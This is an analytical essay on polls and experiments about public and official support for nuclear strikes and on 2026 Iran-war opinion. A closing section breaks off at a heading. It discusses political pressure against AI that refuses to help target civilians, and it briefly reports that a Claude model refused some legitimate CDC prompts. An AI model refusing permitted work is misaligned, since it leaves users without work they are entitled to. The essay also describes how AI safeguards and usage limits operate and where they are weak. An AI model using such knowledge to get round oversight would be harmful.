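The contrast between British and American officials needs care as well, because one significant result and one non-significant result can come from nearly the same effect. In an invented example, public support raises backing for retaliation by 12 points among British officials and by 7 among Americans, each with a margin of error of 10 points. Only the British effect counts as significant. Yet the difference between the two effects is 5 points, with a margin of

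$$\sqrt{10^2+10^2}\approx 14\ \text{points}$$

so there would be no reason to think that the two groups reacted differently at all.

### Threats from other countries

The Indian result is the most uniform, with members of every group finding India's nuclear threats more credible when the Indian public strongly supported them. But these participants were British and American bystanders, and India would be trying to persuade Pakistan's leaders. Pakistani generals have their own sources on Indian intentions and might put less weight on a poll.

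Bystanders' beliefs still matter, because foreign governments decide whether to mediate, evacuate their citizens or pressure one side. The result also gives a government a reason to advertise or encourage hawkish polls. Sukin warns that more hawkish publics could strengthen deterrence while adding to the risks.

The same reasoning might apply to Russia. A Western official who learned that fewer than three in ten Russians agreed with a strike on NATO might take Moscow's nuclear threats less seriously. But voters have more influence over an Indian prime minister than over the Russian president, so officials might reasonably discount Russian polls, whether they show support or opposition. *Atomic Responsiveness* used a democracy for this part of the experiment, and the effect could be smaller for an autocracy.

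*Testing the Firebreak*, which surveyed Indians and Pakistanis, found that the threat of a low-yield nuclear weapon was credible but not necessarily stabilising. Koch, Karl and Wells expect India's public to push its leaders towards escalation more than to restrain them.

### The exchange with Eblenkamp

Florian Eblenkamp, advocacy coordinator at the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), criticized the study. The argument began on social media. Peace Research Center Prague, where several of the researchers work, then published Eblenkamp's response and a reply by Stephen Herzog, another of the study's four researchers, as *Series of policy briefs in response to scholarly article "Atomic Responsiveness"*.

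The dispute is about the study's design, how to interpret it, what it implies for the nuclear taboo, and the proper roles of scholars and activists. In *Public Opinion, Nuclear Weapon Use, and the Perils of Selective Reading*, Herzog (2026) insists on a boundary between analysis and advocacy. The title indicates that he thinks his critic read the article selectively.

Both sides of the debate over abolishing nuclear weapons could cite these findings selectively, each leaving out half of the conclusion. A campaigner for abolition could cite them as proof that changing public opinion restrains governments, while an opponent could use them to argue that a government should prepare its public to accept nuclear use.

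Herzog's boundary is reasonable for designing a survey and reporting its results, but it is harder to keep once researchers draw lessons from them. In her interview, Sukin recommends public education and "norm-reinforcing messaging" to limit the pressure to escalate. This advice is sensible, but it is also a form of advocacy because it assumes the norm against nuclear use should be reinforced.

*Breaking Bad?* found that news of earlier survey results can raise the public's support for war crimes. Such news might also sway legislators and officials if they move towards what they believe the public wants. The remedy is presumably to report the figures with the question wording and the alternatives respondents were offered, since withholding the figures would leave officials to guess what the public thinks.

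### Leaders who shape the opinion they follow

Participants in *Atomic Responsiveness* read one simple description of public opinion. A real government would find several conflicting ones, so an adviser who had already made up his mind could find a respectable survey to support him. In Britain, a minister could cite YouGov's 6% as the public's view of first use, or the far higher support that Dill and colleagues found when a nuclear strike was the better way to stop a chemical attack on London. An American official considering North Korea could report either the preference figure or the much higher approval figure from the same survey.

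People are more willing to support a strike the president has ordered than to order one themselves. A president who knows this may expect that announcing a strike will win over some of the people who opposed it beforehand.

Defense Priorities, an American research organisation that favours military restraint, argues that the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, is not captive to public opinion because he orchestrates it. It says he had to retaliate after killings in spring 2025 caused outrage across India, partly because he had spent years cultivating a tough image. But India waited until 7 May to strike targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir, then described its attack as "focused, measured and non-escalatory". An angry public may therefore have made some response unavoidable while leaving its timing and scale to the government. No nuclear weapons were used, and Modi might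 have less freedom after a nuclear attack.

Governments can also limit their own later choices by what they tell the public about nuclear weapons. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, reports an interviewee's view that India and Pakistan have both presented nuclear weapons to their citizens as essential to national security. Officials may then find it hard to abandon the postures they have advertised.

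Chatham House also gives the American example of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, who after Hiroshima presented the bombing as a decision that the government had carefully weighed against invading Japan. That version still dominates public memory, although many historians have challenged it. The Iran survey asked Americans to choose between a bomb and an invasion, and many of them must have seen that choice before in accounts of 1945. Some of the willingness that Sagan and Valentino measured may therefore come from a government's defence of its own decision. A survey could test this by telling half its respondents about the historians' objections before they read about Mashhad.

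### From a sample of officials to one president

Legislators and officials are hard to recruit, and small samples hide all but large effects. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 117 British members of parliament in October 2024, or 18% of the House of Commons. If researchers split a group of that size in half and opinion is evenly divided, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{58}+\frac{0.25}{59}}\approx 18\ \text{percentage points}$$

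A survey of this kind could easily miss a 10-point effect, which would be large enough to matter in a close cabinet argument. Members who answer may also differ from those who don't.

Researchers can partly make up for this by running the same experiment on the public. Schwartz and Horowitz did so with a story in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO to stay out. Across their studies, explicit nuclear threats were more credible and more effective than vague ones. But the public thought an accidental launch was more likely when the threat relied on an automated launch system than when humans controlled the system, while legislators did not. Citizens are a fair substitute for legislators only on some questions, and it is hard to know in advance which ones.

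Even a large sample gives only an average effect, but one person decides whether to launch. In the example above, public support raised the share of officials who endorsed a strike from 20% to 35%. If nobody reacts against public opinion, 15 officials in 100 follow it, 20 would endorse the strike whatever the public thought, and 65 would oppose it regardless. The experiment does not show which of these groups a president would resemble. A second-term president also faces no further election, but may still care about the party's fortunes or about being popular.

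The experiments are more informative about the officials around the president, who draft and debate the options and estimate the casualties. If favourable polls make some of them more willing to propose a nuclear strike, the president may see that option more often and hear fewer objections to it. Polls need time to have this influence, though. After a long conventional war like the one in the Iran story, a government would have months of polls to read, but a president answering a missile attack might have minutes. A British prime minister makes part of the decision long beforehand, in sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government.

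Logan argues that officers and strategists are more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons because they know more about them and think about them more. Presidents can be elected without having done either, so a new president with no background in defence might begin with attitudes closer to the public's than to those of the officers giving the briefing. Those officers cannot veto an order merely because they think it unwise, though they can object to one they think unlawful. Logan cites a CNN report from November 2017 in which the general then commanding American nuclear forces said he would push back against an "illegal" order to strike.

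## Public demand for the means to retaliate

Most of the strikes described in these surveys would be first use. No president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945, but nuclear-armed democracies have to decide every few decades whether to replace ageing missiles and submarines, and voters can influence that decision.

### Owning, threatening, retaliating, striking first

People who say they support nuclear deterrence may mean that they want their country to own nuclear weapons, want it to threaten enemies with them, would approve of nuclear retaliation, or would approve of first use. A person can hold one of these attitudes without the others. Someone might want the weapons only as a bluff and hope that no prime minister would fire them, even after an attack. Someone else might wish their country had never built the weapons but still want it to answer a nuclear strike with the ones it has.

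In March 2024, YouGov asked 2,217 Americans about most of these attitudes. The table compares their answers with those of Britons in the same study.

| Answer | Americans (%) | Britons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No country should have nuclear weapons | 49 | 66 |
| Countries that have nuclear weapons should keep them | 19 | 14 |
| My country's nuclear weapons make me feel safer | 36 | 29 |
| My country should answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons | 62 | 55 |
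| My country may use nuclear weapons first | 17 | 6 |

At least 45% of Americans (62 − 17) and 49% of Britons (55 − 6) would therefore support retaliation but not first use. In Human Security Lab's 2025 military survey, most of those who wanted limits on nuclear use would likewise allow it only in retaliation.

Many people also support retaliation with weapons that they think no country should have. Their views on disarmament help explain this. Most Americans (56%) and Britons (65%) want nuclear-armed states to disarm only if all the others do, and only 11% in each country want them to disarm regardless. A voter with the majority view can hope for abolition and still choose a party that would keep the arsenal for now.

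Wanting to threaten an enemy is the hardest of these attitudes to find in polls. The closest question in the table is whether nuclear weapons make people feel safer, since the weapons could hardly do so except by frightening an enemy. Fewer than four in ten said yes in either country, and many felt neither safer nor less safe.

### How many would retaliate

The British majority for nuclear retaliation disappears when people are offered alternatives. YouGov asked Britons how the West should respond to a nuclear attack on a British city, and the options included conventional war, action short of war and no response. Slightly more people chose conventional war (31%) than nuclear retaliation (27%). Support for nuclear retaliation was 17% if the attack was a small one on British forces, 14% if it hit an American city and 7% if it hit a Ukrainian one. Men were much more likely than women to choose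 nuclear retaliation for an attack on a British city (43% against 13%), although more women were unsure. The surveys differ in other ways, but it looks as if about half the people who would support a nuclear counterattack would prefer another option.

British submarine commanders carry sealed letters, to be opened only after the threat of retaliation has failed to prevent an attack. The traditional options for the orders inside include retaliating, holding fire and leaving the decision to the commander. When YouGov (2026) asked 8,029 Britons in June which they would pick, no answer drew more than 33%, so at most a third chose retaliation. Some people may support promising retaliation beforehand but become less willing to order it once it can no longer prevent the attack.

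These polls contain little information about the people a British strike would kill. The closest figure to a death toll comes from a 2016 parliamentary debate, in which Theresa May, then prime minister, was asked whether she would authorise a strike that could kill 100,000 innocent people, and said she would. According to The Independent's *Majority of Britons would be prepared to launch a nuclear strike*, 59% told YouGov that they would do the same in her position, in circumstances that warranted retaliation. It is unclear how many of them were considering the figure of 100,000.

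In a survey of 24 countries, Sukin and colleagues asked people in 20 of them whether they would approve of the United States using nuclear weapons after an attack on one of its allies, usually a Russian attack on a NATO member other than their own country. Depending on the country, between 62% and 87% approved if the attack was nuclear, and between 30% and 67% if it was conventional. The national figures average 74% and 53%. Respondents in Japan, India and Indonesia considered an attack on their own country instead, and they too were more willing to approve of an American nuclear response when the attack was nuclear. In Japan, for example, 77% approved after a nuclear attack and 59% after a conventional one.

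The 53% who approved of using nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack were supporting first use, which only 17% of Americans and 6% of Britons accept when YouGov asks about it in general terms. Describing an attack seems to raise support here, as it did in the Iran survey. Most of these respondents were also judging what a foreign government should do with its own weapons, which may have affected their answers. They read nothing about where the American weapons would land or how many people they would kill.

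The retaliation in *Testing the Firebreak* was against military targets, and none of these studies measures support for retaliating against a city when the number of dead is stated. Approval of the strike on Mashhad barely depended on the death toll, but the same may not be true of people whose own city has just been destroyed. They might care even less about the number, or they might be more aware of what it means.

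### Does a threat create a demand?

The United States has long been deliberately vague about how it would respond to a chemical or biological attack, a policy known as calculated ambiguity. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" for using such weapons. His secretary of state, James Baker, made public opinion part of the threat by saying that the "American people will demand vengeance".

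Scott Sagan argued in 2000 that hints of this kind could catch a president in a "commitment trap". If the enemy used chemical weapons anyway, the president would feel compelled to reply with nuclear ones to avoid losing face at home and abroad for having bluffed. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, who also ran the Korean experiment on gas and nuclear weapons, tested the domestic half of this argument on 1,001 American adults recruited through Prolific.

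Each respondent read one of six versions of a story about a fictional President Smith, who announces on social media that North Korea is about to launch a chemical attack. In the announcement, Smith either makes no threat, promises a devastating response and says that all military options are on the table, or explicitly threatens to use the American nuclear arsenal. Two days later North Korea attacks the Japanese island of Okinawa with chemical weapons, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. Smith then orders either a nuclear or a non-nuclear military response. Respondents rated his handling of the crisis on a seven-point scale.

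Write $A$ for the average approval in a version. The price of bluffing is how much worse Smith does after a conventional response if he had threatened more:

$$A(\text{no threat, conventional})-A(\text{threat, conventional})$$

A trap needs more than a positive price. Using nuclear weapons must also be the more popular way out:

$$A(\text{threat, nuclear})>A(\text{threat, conventional})$$

The vague threat met neither condition. Smith's approval after a conventional response was about the same whether he had hinted at nuclear use or made no threat. After a hint, people approved of him significantly less if he used nuclear weapons than if he did not. Approval of a conventional response was significantly lower only when Smith had explicitly promised a nuclear one. Neither threat detectably changed how many people preferred a nuclear strike.

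To test whether people had forgiven the vague threat because they missed the hint, the researchers asked another 151 people how likely various responses were after each threat. Respondents thought nuclear use only slightly more likely after the explicit threat, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers infer that people notice the hint but do not regard it as a promise. That is plausible, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 151.

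The conventional option was still an attack on North Korea, so the experiment does not show how the public would treat a president who made a threat and then did nothing. It also tested a response to chemical weapons, so a nuclear strike would have been first use. After a nuclear attack on Okinawa, Americans might be less satisfied with conventional bombs. A president who believed in the trap could also fall into it, whatever voters would have thought.

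### Supporting the bomb and the ban

Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog designed their 24-country survey to find out whether the same people support deterrence and disarmament. They gave each respondent two scores from zero to three. The deterrence score counts approval of an American nuclear response to a nuclear attack, approval of an American nuclear response to a conventional attack, and approval of the respondent's own government building nuclear weapons or adding to those it has. The disarmament score counts strong disagreement that nuclear use can be morally justified, support for a smaller American arsenal, and support for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a United Nations treaty in force since 2021 that bans possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons.

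The most common score was two points on each. In every country, a majority scored at least one point on both. Sukin and colleagues found much the same among veterans, people with graduate degrees and people who often read about politics, so ignorance does not fully explain the pattern. They suggest that people may want deterrence now and disarmament later, prefer disarmament but fall back on deterrence if it fails, or want weapons for their own country and a ban for everyone else.

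The scores probably overstate the contradiction. A Nigerian can consistently want both a smaller American arsenal and a Nigerian bomb as a way to change the balance of power. Someone who supports the treaty and would also approve of American retaliation for a nuclear attack scores a point on each side, but these views are no more inconsistent than wanting to abolish war and being willing to defend one's country in one. The question described the treaty as seeking to ban nuclear weapons "worldwide", so respondents could support it without wanting their own country to disarm alone. Five of the six points come from approving of something, so people who tend to agree with survey proposals will score highly on both sides.

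More surprisingly, support for the nuclear ban treaty was high in richer and poorer countries alike, ranging from 68% to 85%. It averaged 75% in countries under American nuclear protection and 77% in non-nuclear countries without it. Scholars often assume that governments and publics in poorer countries reject nuclear weapons on moral grounds, since many of those countries belong to nuclear-weapon-free zones and negotiated the treaty.

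Majorities in eight countries would approve of their own government building nuclear weapons or adding to them: Egypt (85%), Saudi Arabia (79%), India (75%), South Korea (69%), Turkey (66%), Indonesia (62%), Taiwan (60%) and Nigeria (56%). Indonesia and Nigeria have ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Wealth predicts approval poorly, since majorities approved in rich South Korea and Taiwan but only about four in ten did in poorer Mexico and South Africa. Sukin and colleagues point to security threats, an explanation that fits most of the eight but not Indonesia or Nigeria.

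The samples matched each country's population on age and, in most cases, sex, but came from online panels, which may miss many rural and less educated people in poorer countries. Respondents also had to approve or disapprove. GlobeScan's *Global Attitudes toward Nuclear Weapons*, which allowed a neutral answer, found that 36% of people in 27 non-nuclear countries favoured their country developing nuclear weapons, 37% were against and 27% were neutral. Support was again strongest in Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Indonesia.

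### South Korea and Britain

South Koreans have debated for years whether to build their own nuclear weapons, and 69% approved of doing so in 2023. Distrust of American protection does not fully explain this support, which is also high among South Koreans who trust the American promise. Most South Koreans expect the United States to respond militarily to a North Korean nuclear attack. Some may want insurance in case a future American president breaks the promise, and others may want the status or independence that nuclear weapons seem to bring. Wanting to own nuclear weapons evidently does not mean wanting to use them first, since most South Koreans in Sukin's earlier experiment opposed first use against the North.

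Britain already has nuclear weapons, carried on submarines armed with Trident missiles. Clements and Thomson (2021), in *The ‘ultimate insurance’ or an ‘irrelevance’ for national security needs?*, trace British polls back to 1952 and find that support for unilateral nuclear disarmament was always a minority view. In their own survey of 2,002 people in April 2017, 61% agreed that Britain should keep its nuclear weapons and 17% disagreed. In YouGov polls between 2013 and 2021, 54–66% favoured replacing Trident in some form, including with a cheaper and less powerful system. In September 2025, 58% of the 3,000 people surveyed for PwC's *Forces for Change* wanted Britain to remain a nuclear power for the next 20 years.

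British Pugwash (2023), a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports lower support for British possession, at 40%. The same poll found 48% opposed to British first use, far below the 83% who called it unacceptable in YouGov's 2024 survey. Both figures are low probably because the poll drew more neutral or undecided answers than the others, so the lower support for possession need not mean that the public is more anti-nuclear.

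Fewer people support enlarging a nuclear arsenal than keeping one. Only 36% of Britons, 39% of French people and 34% of Americans told Sukin and colleagues that they would approve of their government building more nuclear weapons. Britain had announced in 2021 that it would raise the limit on its stockpile from 180 warheads to 260.

### From approving a strike to voting for submarines

If so many people would approve of nuclear strikes, it is tempting to conclude that democracies keep retaliatory forces because voters demand them. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

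1. Many citizens would approve of a nuclear strike in answer to a nuclear attack.
2. For that reason, they want their country to have a retaliatory capability.
3. They want it enough to pay for it, or to vote on it.
4. Parties keep or build such forces to win their votes.
5. Only forces aimed at cities will satisfy these voters.

There is good evidence that many people approve of retaliation, at least when asked a plain yes-or-no question. It is less clear that they want nuclear weapons for this reason. In Britain, similar shares of the public support retaliation and keeping the arsenal, but these may not be the same people, and even if they are, one attitude may not cause the other. Some people want the weapons so that nobody will ever have to retaliate. The experiments on first use provide even less evidence of demand for the means to retaliate, because a country does not need forces that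 can survive a nuclear attack to strike first at an enemy like the Iran in the 2015 story.

The evidence that people would pay or vote for these forces is weak. Clements and Thomson note that defence matters less to British voters than domestic policy, both in general and at elections. It has become more prominent lately, but opinion changes quickly. Ipsos' *Britons split on increased defence spending* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 37% wanted to spend more on defence even at the cost of higher taxes, more borrowing or other services, down from 48% in March. By mid-June, after the defence secretary resigned, 47% wanted higher defence spending, and Ipsos' *Defence becomes a greater public spending priority for Britons* (2026) reports that the share who would prioritise defence for more money rose 13 points in a month, to 33%. None of this is specifically a demand for nuclear forces. The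 short-term priorities PwC lists from its survey are a larger army, missile defence, cyber capabilities and the ability to sustain a long conflict.

Parties' behaviour has more than one possible explanation. Labour promised to renew Trident in its manifestos of 2015, 2017 and 2019, although Jeremy Corbyn, its leader for the last two of those elections, had long opposed nuclear weapons. Fear of voters could explain this, but so could the views of Labour's members of parliament, many of whom supported renewal. Parties may also influence voters. Clements and Thomson found that, among the main parties' supporters, Conservatives were the keenest to keep the weapons, as one would expect if people take their view of a remote subject from the party they already trust. When both main parties promise renewal, voters who dislike it have little chance to show how much they care. In the study described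 by Peace Research Center Prague, public support influenced officials less consistently on retaliation than on first use.

These surveys don't show that voters require forces aimed at cities. A submarine that survives a first attack can fire at a naval base as well as at a capital. Strikes on military targets could still kill enormous numbers of people living nearby, but a government can plan them without making civilians the target, as noncombatant immunity requires. One could object that a small arsenal cannot destroy enough military targets to frighten a large enemy, so only a threat to its cities will deter it. Polls of the country making the threat can't settle this, because it depends on what the enemy fears.

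Some voters might insist that their country destroy an enemy city if it lost one of its own. The share of Britons choosing nuclear retaliation was 10 points higher when the enemy had hit a British city than when it had hit British forces, but respondents were not asked what Britain should hit in return. Many Americans would tolerate an attack on Mashhad, but that does not mean they would vote against a party that aimed its submarines' missiles at targets other than cities.

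## What the 2026 war with Iran shows about answers to hypothetical wars

Sagan and Valentino invented a war with Iran to recreate the choice that the American government faced in August 1945. In their 2015 survey, 59% of Americans approved of a nuclear strike. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and most Americans have opposed the war in nearly every poll since. This opposition doesn't contradict the 2015 result, because the real war lacks most of the conditions under which those people approved of a strike.

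### The invented war and the real one

The attack came while the United States and Iran were still negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme, according to Defense Priorities. The first strikes killed Ayatollah Khamenei. A ceasefire began in early April, and the United States imposed a naval blockade within days. The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding in June. Turse (2026) reported in *Another Trump Ceasefire With Iran Crumbles* that the ceasefire had collapsed by 8 July. In early December, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), the talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start of the war.

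| | The 2015 story | The 2026 war |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacked first | Iran | The United States and Israel |
| Congress | Declared war unanimously | Had not authorised the war when it began |
| American military deaths | 2,403 on the carrier, then 10,000 in the invasion, with 20,000 more expected | 13 by 1 May, and several more in late July |
| Ground invasion | Stalled on the way to Tehran | None |
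| American aim | Immediate, unconditional surrender | Goals such as ending Iran's nuclear programme, pursued partly through talks |
| Iran's ability to fight back | Air force and air defences destroyed | Closed the Strait of Hormuz, and in December was still attacking ships |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports 13 dead, while the invasion in the story had already killed more than 700 times as many. Angus Reid Institute's *Iran War* lists reopening the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil, among the American defence secretary's publicly stated goals. A president could perhaps have argued that a devastating strike would reopen the strait, but not that it would save 20,000 soldiers from a battle for Tehran.

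The real war is more like the North Korea scenario in the 2019 survey, in which the United States considers striking a country that has not attacked it. President Trump's main goal in attacking Iran, the Inquirer reports, was to stop it from developing nuclear weapons. A little over a third of Americans in the 2019 survey supported a preventive attack on North Korea, and 34% supported the war with Iran in early April 2026. The match may be a coincidence, since North Korea, unlike Iran, could have replied with nuclear weapons, and the 2026 figure comes from five weeks into a war. Still, the similarity slightly strengthens the case for using invented scenarios to gauge support for real wars.

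### Support for the war

In *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*, Ramsay and Gallagher (2026) reviewed American polls from the first two months of the war. The table combines some of their figures with YouGov results, including a poll taken just before the war (YouGov, 2026), and with a July poll by the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago (AP-NORC, *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting*).

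| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | What people judged | In favour (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–23 February | YouGov | Using military force to attack Iran | 27 | 49 |
| 28 February–1 March | CNN | "the US decision to take military action in Iran" | 41 | 60 |
| 28 February–2 March | Fox News | "the current U.S. military action" | 50 | 50 |
| 2–4 March | Marist | American military action | 44 | 56 |
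| 3–6 April | YouGov | The war with Iran | 34 | 53 |
| 17–20 April | YouGov | The war with Iran | 31 | 58 |
| 10–13 July | YouGov | Whether attacking was the right decision | 27 | 57 |
| 23–27 July | AP-NORC | Whether the war has been worth fighting | 33 | 64 |

In July, opponents of the decision to attack outnumbered supporters by 30 points. The Vietnam War took six years to become that unpopular, according to Small Wars Journal's *American Public Sours to Iran War [Much] Faster Than Vietnam* (2026).

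Presidents often become more popular when a war or crisis begins, which political scientists call a rally-round-the-flag effect. Jimmy Carter gained 26 points after Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, and George W. Bush gained 39 after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trump's average approval was 41% just before the war and 39% by 7 April, so there was clearly no large rally. Ramsay and Gallagher point out that he was doing other unpopular things, such as imposing tariffs, so the war's own effect is hard to isolate.

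Such rallies may be one reason why more people in the experiments approved of nuclear strikes than preferred them. The YouGov polls show a modest rally after the war with Iran began. Support rose from 27% for attacking Iran before the war to 34% for the war itself in April, still well short of a majority. Opposition also rose, from 49% to 53%, as fewer people remained unsure.

But the Carter and Bush rallies followed attacks on Americans or American territory, and the war in the 2015 story also follows such an attack. According to Small Wars Journal, 90% of Americans favoured the attack on Afghanistan in 2001. The flat ratings of 2026 therefore don't show how the public would respond if Iran killed 2,403 people on an aircraft carrier.

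Question wording also affected the results. Ramsay and Gallagher found less support when questions used the word "war" than when they used "military action" or "strikes". Defense News' *Just one in three Americans backs Iran war* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll on the first day of the attack, 27% approved and 29% chose the "unsure" option. In mid-March, when people were asked only whether they supported or opposed the strikes, 37% supported them. The lack of an "unsure" option may have raised the 59% figure from 2015 in the same way.

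Answers about peace depended just as much on the details. In a YouGov (2026) poll at the end of May, 68% wanted a deal to end the war as quickly as possible, but only 34% favoured one that let Iran keep its enriched uranium. People who say they want peace may therefore disagree about the terms, much as people who say they oppose first use would still make exceptions.

### Threats to civilians and nuclear decisions

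On 7 April, Trump warned on social media that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran came to terms. Squassoni (2026), in *Nuclear costs of the Iran War*, writes that the threat alarmed many nuclear weapons experts, who thought it could only mean nuclear use. Responsible Statecraft, however, writes that Washington made no explicit nuclear threats apart from Trump's occasional outbursts online.

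In an ABC News/Washington Post poll later that month, 75% of Americans reacted negatively to the post (53% of all respondents did so strongly) and 20% reacted positively. Of the questions in Ramsay and Gallagher's review, this one comes closest to the destruction of a whole population. But it was about a post, and by then people knew that a ceasefire had followed. Someone could think the post was shameful or bad diplomacy and still approve of bombing Mashhad to rescue an army.

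The Institute for Global Affairs' *War President* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults taken from 24 to 27 April, asked about a more specific act, striking civilian infrastructure to get the Strait of Hormuz reopened. It found that 55% considered this morally unacceptable and 25% considered it acceptable. About 80% of respondents in Carpenter and Montgomery's survey had agreed with the general statement that attacking civilians is wrong, but this question set a moral principle against a military gain. However, the gain was only an open shipping lane, and destroying a bridge or a power station is not the same as killing 100,000 people. The poll supports the view that many Americans object to harming civilians when doing so would not save American soldiers, but it can't show how many would still object if it would save them.

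Opinion was more evenly divided on the harm already done. In late March, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 45% thought the United States was doing enough to avoid civilian casualties and 41% thought it was not.

AP-NORC's *Most say the United States' recent military actions against Iran have gone* (2026) reports that in late March 27% of Americans had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in Trump's decisions on nuclear use, while more than half had little or none. Nearly the same shares trusted him on using force abroad and on dealing with adversaries. Ramsay and Gallagher infer that people were giving a general judgement of Trump, which seems right and makes the 27% a poor measure of attitudes to nuclear weapons. Even a June 2025 survey of military-trained Americans came closer to measuring those attitudes. UMass Amherst reports that 44% of the respondents who wanted limits on nuclear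 use would require a second authority to approve it.

There seems to be no 2026 poll that asked Americans directly whether they would approve of a nuclear strike on Iran. Apart from the question on trust, Ramsay and Gallagher found only three questions on the nuclear issue in the first two months, all about Iran's programme. At the start of the war, YouGov (2026) found that 44% thought nuclear war was more likely than five years earlier, but this does not measure approval of a nuclear strike. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* came out in June 2026 but uses data collected before the war.

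### A president with a name

The president in the 2015 story has no name or party, and Congress backs the war unanimously, so respondents get no hint that people like them might oppose it. In the YouGov poll of early April 2026, 67% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats supported the real war, a gap of 58 points. In the 2024 repeat of the Iran story, the gap between the parties on the smaller nuclear strike was 23 points. The conventional war under Trump divided the parties much more than the hypothetical nuclear strike under an unnamed president, though the questions are too different for a strict comparison.

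The start of the war drove Republicans and Democrats further apart. YouGov (2026) measured net support for overthrowing Iran's government by force, the percentage in favor minus the percentage opposed, before and after the attack. It rose from +39 to +50 among Republicans and fell from −52 to −64 among Democrats. Because these changes partly cancelled out, the national figure fell only from −9 to −14. Naming Trump in the Iran story might likewise widen the party gap a good deal without changing the overall percentage much.

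Distrust could also change the overall percentage, because a president has to persuade people of things an experimenter can simply state, such as that Iran attacked first and that the strike will save 20,000 soldiers. YouGov's *Three-quarters of Americans are concerned about U.S. getting too involved in Iran* found in March 2026 that 33% thought Iran had posed an imminent threat and 45% did not. Only 24% believed Trump's claim that the war would be "over pretty quickly".

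Suppose, to take invented figures, that 40% of the public believed a president who said that bombing Mashhad would end the war. If 59% of the believers approved of the strike, as in 2015, along with 20% of everyone else, total approval would be

$$0.40\times 59+0.60\times 20\approx 36\%$$

The experiment could accurately measure approval among people who accept its premises and still overestimate public approval by more than 20 points. Those people would probably be mostly the president's supporters, and if the president's party was also the more hawkish one, public approval would be somewhat higher.

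What people think the law permits may also depend on their party. In the University of Maryland Critical Issues Poll, 55% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats called the war legal under American law. Carpenter and Montgomery are no doubt right to expect officials and human rights groups to bring up the law in a real war, but a president's supporters might not believe them.

A named president may not always reduce support. George W. Bush narrowly won a disputed election, yet his approval reached 90% after the attacks of September 11, 2001. An Iranian attack like the one in the story might also raise approval of a president whom half the country distrusts, but the 2026 polls can't settle whether it would.

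### Testing the 2015 result

Sagan and Valentino found that a majority approves of the strike if Iran attacks first, thousands of Americans are already dead, and destroying a city would end the war. A poll could count against this finding only if those conditions held and most people still disapproved. Low support for a war that America started doesn't indicate whether approval under those conditions would be 59% or 30%.

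The polls do raise doubt about how the country would get into those circumstances. In the story, an invasion is already under way when the dilemma arises, but in early April 2026 only 15% of Americans favoured sending ground troops into Iran and 62% opposed it. Even among Republicans, more opposed it than favoured it. Some of Carpenter and Montgomery's respondents likewise said that they would never have entered the war. An attack on a carrier might overcome public opposition, but without one, that opposition would make an invasion, and therefore the choice between Tehran and Mashhad, less likely.

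Experiments can be made more like real politics. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes a 2025 study in which Sagan and Valentino gave Americans both hawkish and dovish arguments, as people would hear them during a war. An obvious next step is to repeat the 2015 story, with "the president" for half the respondents and "President Trump" for the other half.

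The war has made even that harder, because people told today that Iran attacked first will remember that in 2026 it did not. The version with a settlement also lets Khamenei, who is now dead, stay on as a spiritual leader. A story about a different country would avoid these problems, but its results could not be compared directly with those from 2015.

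## Political pressure against AI that refuses to attack civilians

Suppose the war in the 2015 story breaks out a few years from now. The army is stuck on the road to Tehran, and the president orders a strike on Mashhad. The planners rely on AI software to choose aim points and estimate casualties, but the software refuses to help because the strike targets civilians. If most of the public would have approved of the strike, voters may blame whoever designed the software to refuse. Politicians who expect that reaction might ban such refusals in advance, and companies might never build them in.

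The worry that public pressure would end an AI's refusal to attack civilians depends on four assumptions: much of the public would approve of the strike, the same people would object to an AI that wouldn't help with it, their objection would reach governments or companies, and the resulting pressure would remove the refusal. The surveys about nuclear strikes cover only the first assumption.

### Contracts, company policies and training

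An AI system can "refuse" in at least three ways. Refusal by contract means the customer promises not to use the software for certain tasks, although the software might perform them if asked. Refusal by company policy means the supplier decides what it will sell and to whom, or runs filters that block some requests. Refusal by training means the developer trains the model to decline certain requests.

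Anthropic, an American AI company, has used all three kinds of protection in its products, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow human values and intentions. Separate safeguards on the commercial version can detect harmful use and sometimes stop it, and customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security work, has a much weaker safeguard, which cannot intervene and records risk scores that Anthropic can't see. The usage policy for military work is purely contractual, since Anthropic has no technical means to enforce it and cannot read what the military types.

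The same order notes that in 2025 the commercial version of Claude did refuse some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nobody seems to have thought the refusals were malicious.

Political pressure can change some of the three kinds of refusal faster than others. Lawyers can rewrite a contract in a day, and a new chief executive can reverse a company policy. Changing what a model has learned to refuse takes longer, because Anthropic has to train a replacement. Trained refusals are also harder for a customer to see in advance. Lawfare reports that the government's stated case against Anthropic included concern about undisclosed guardrails in its products.

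### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

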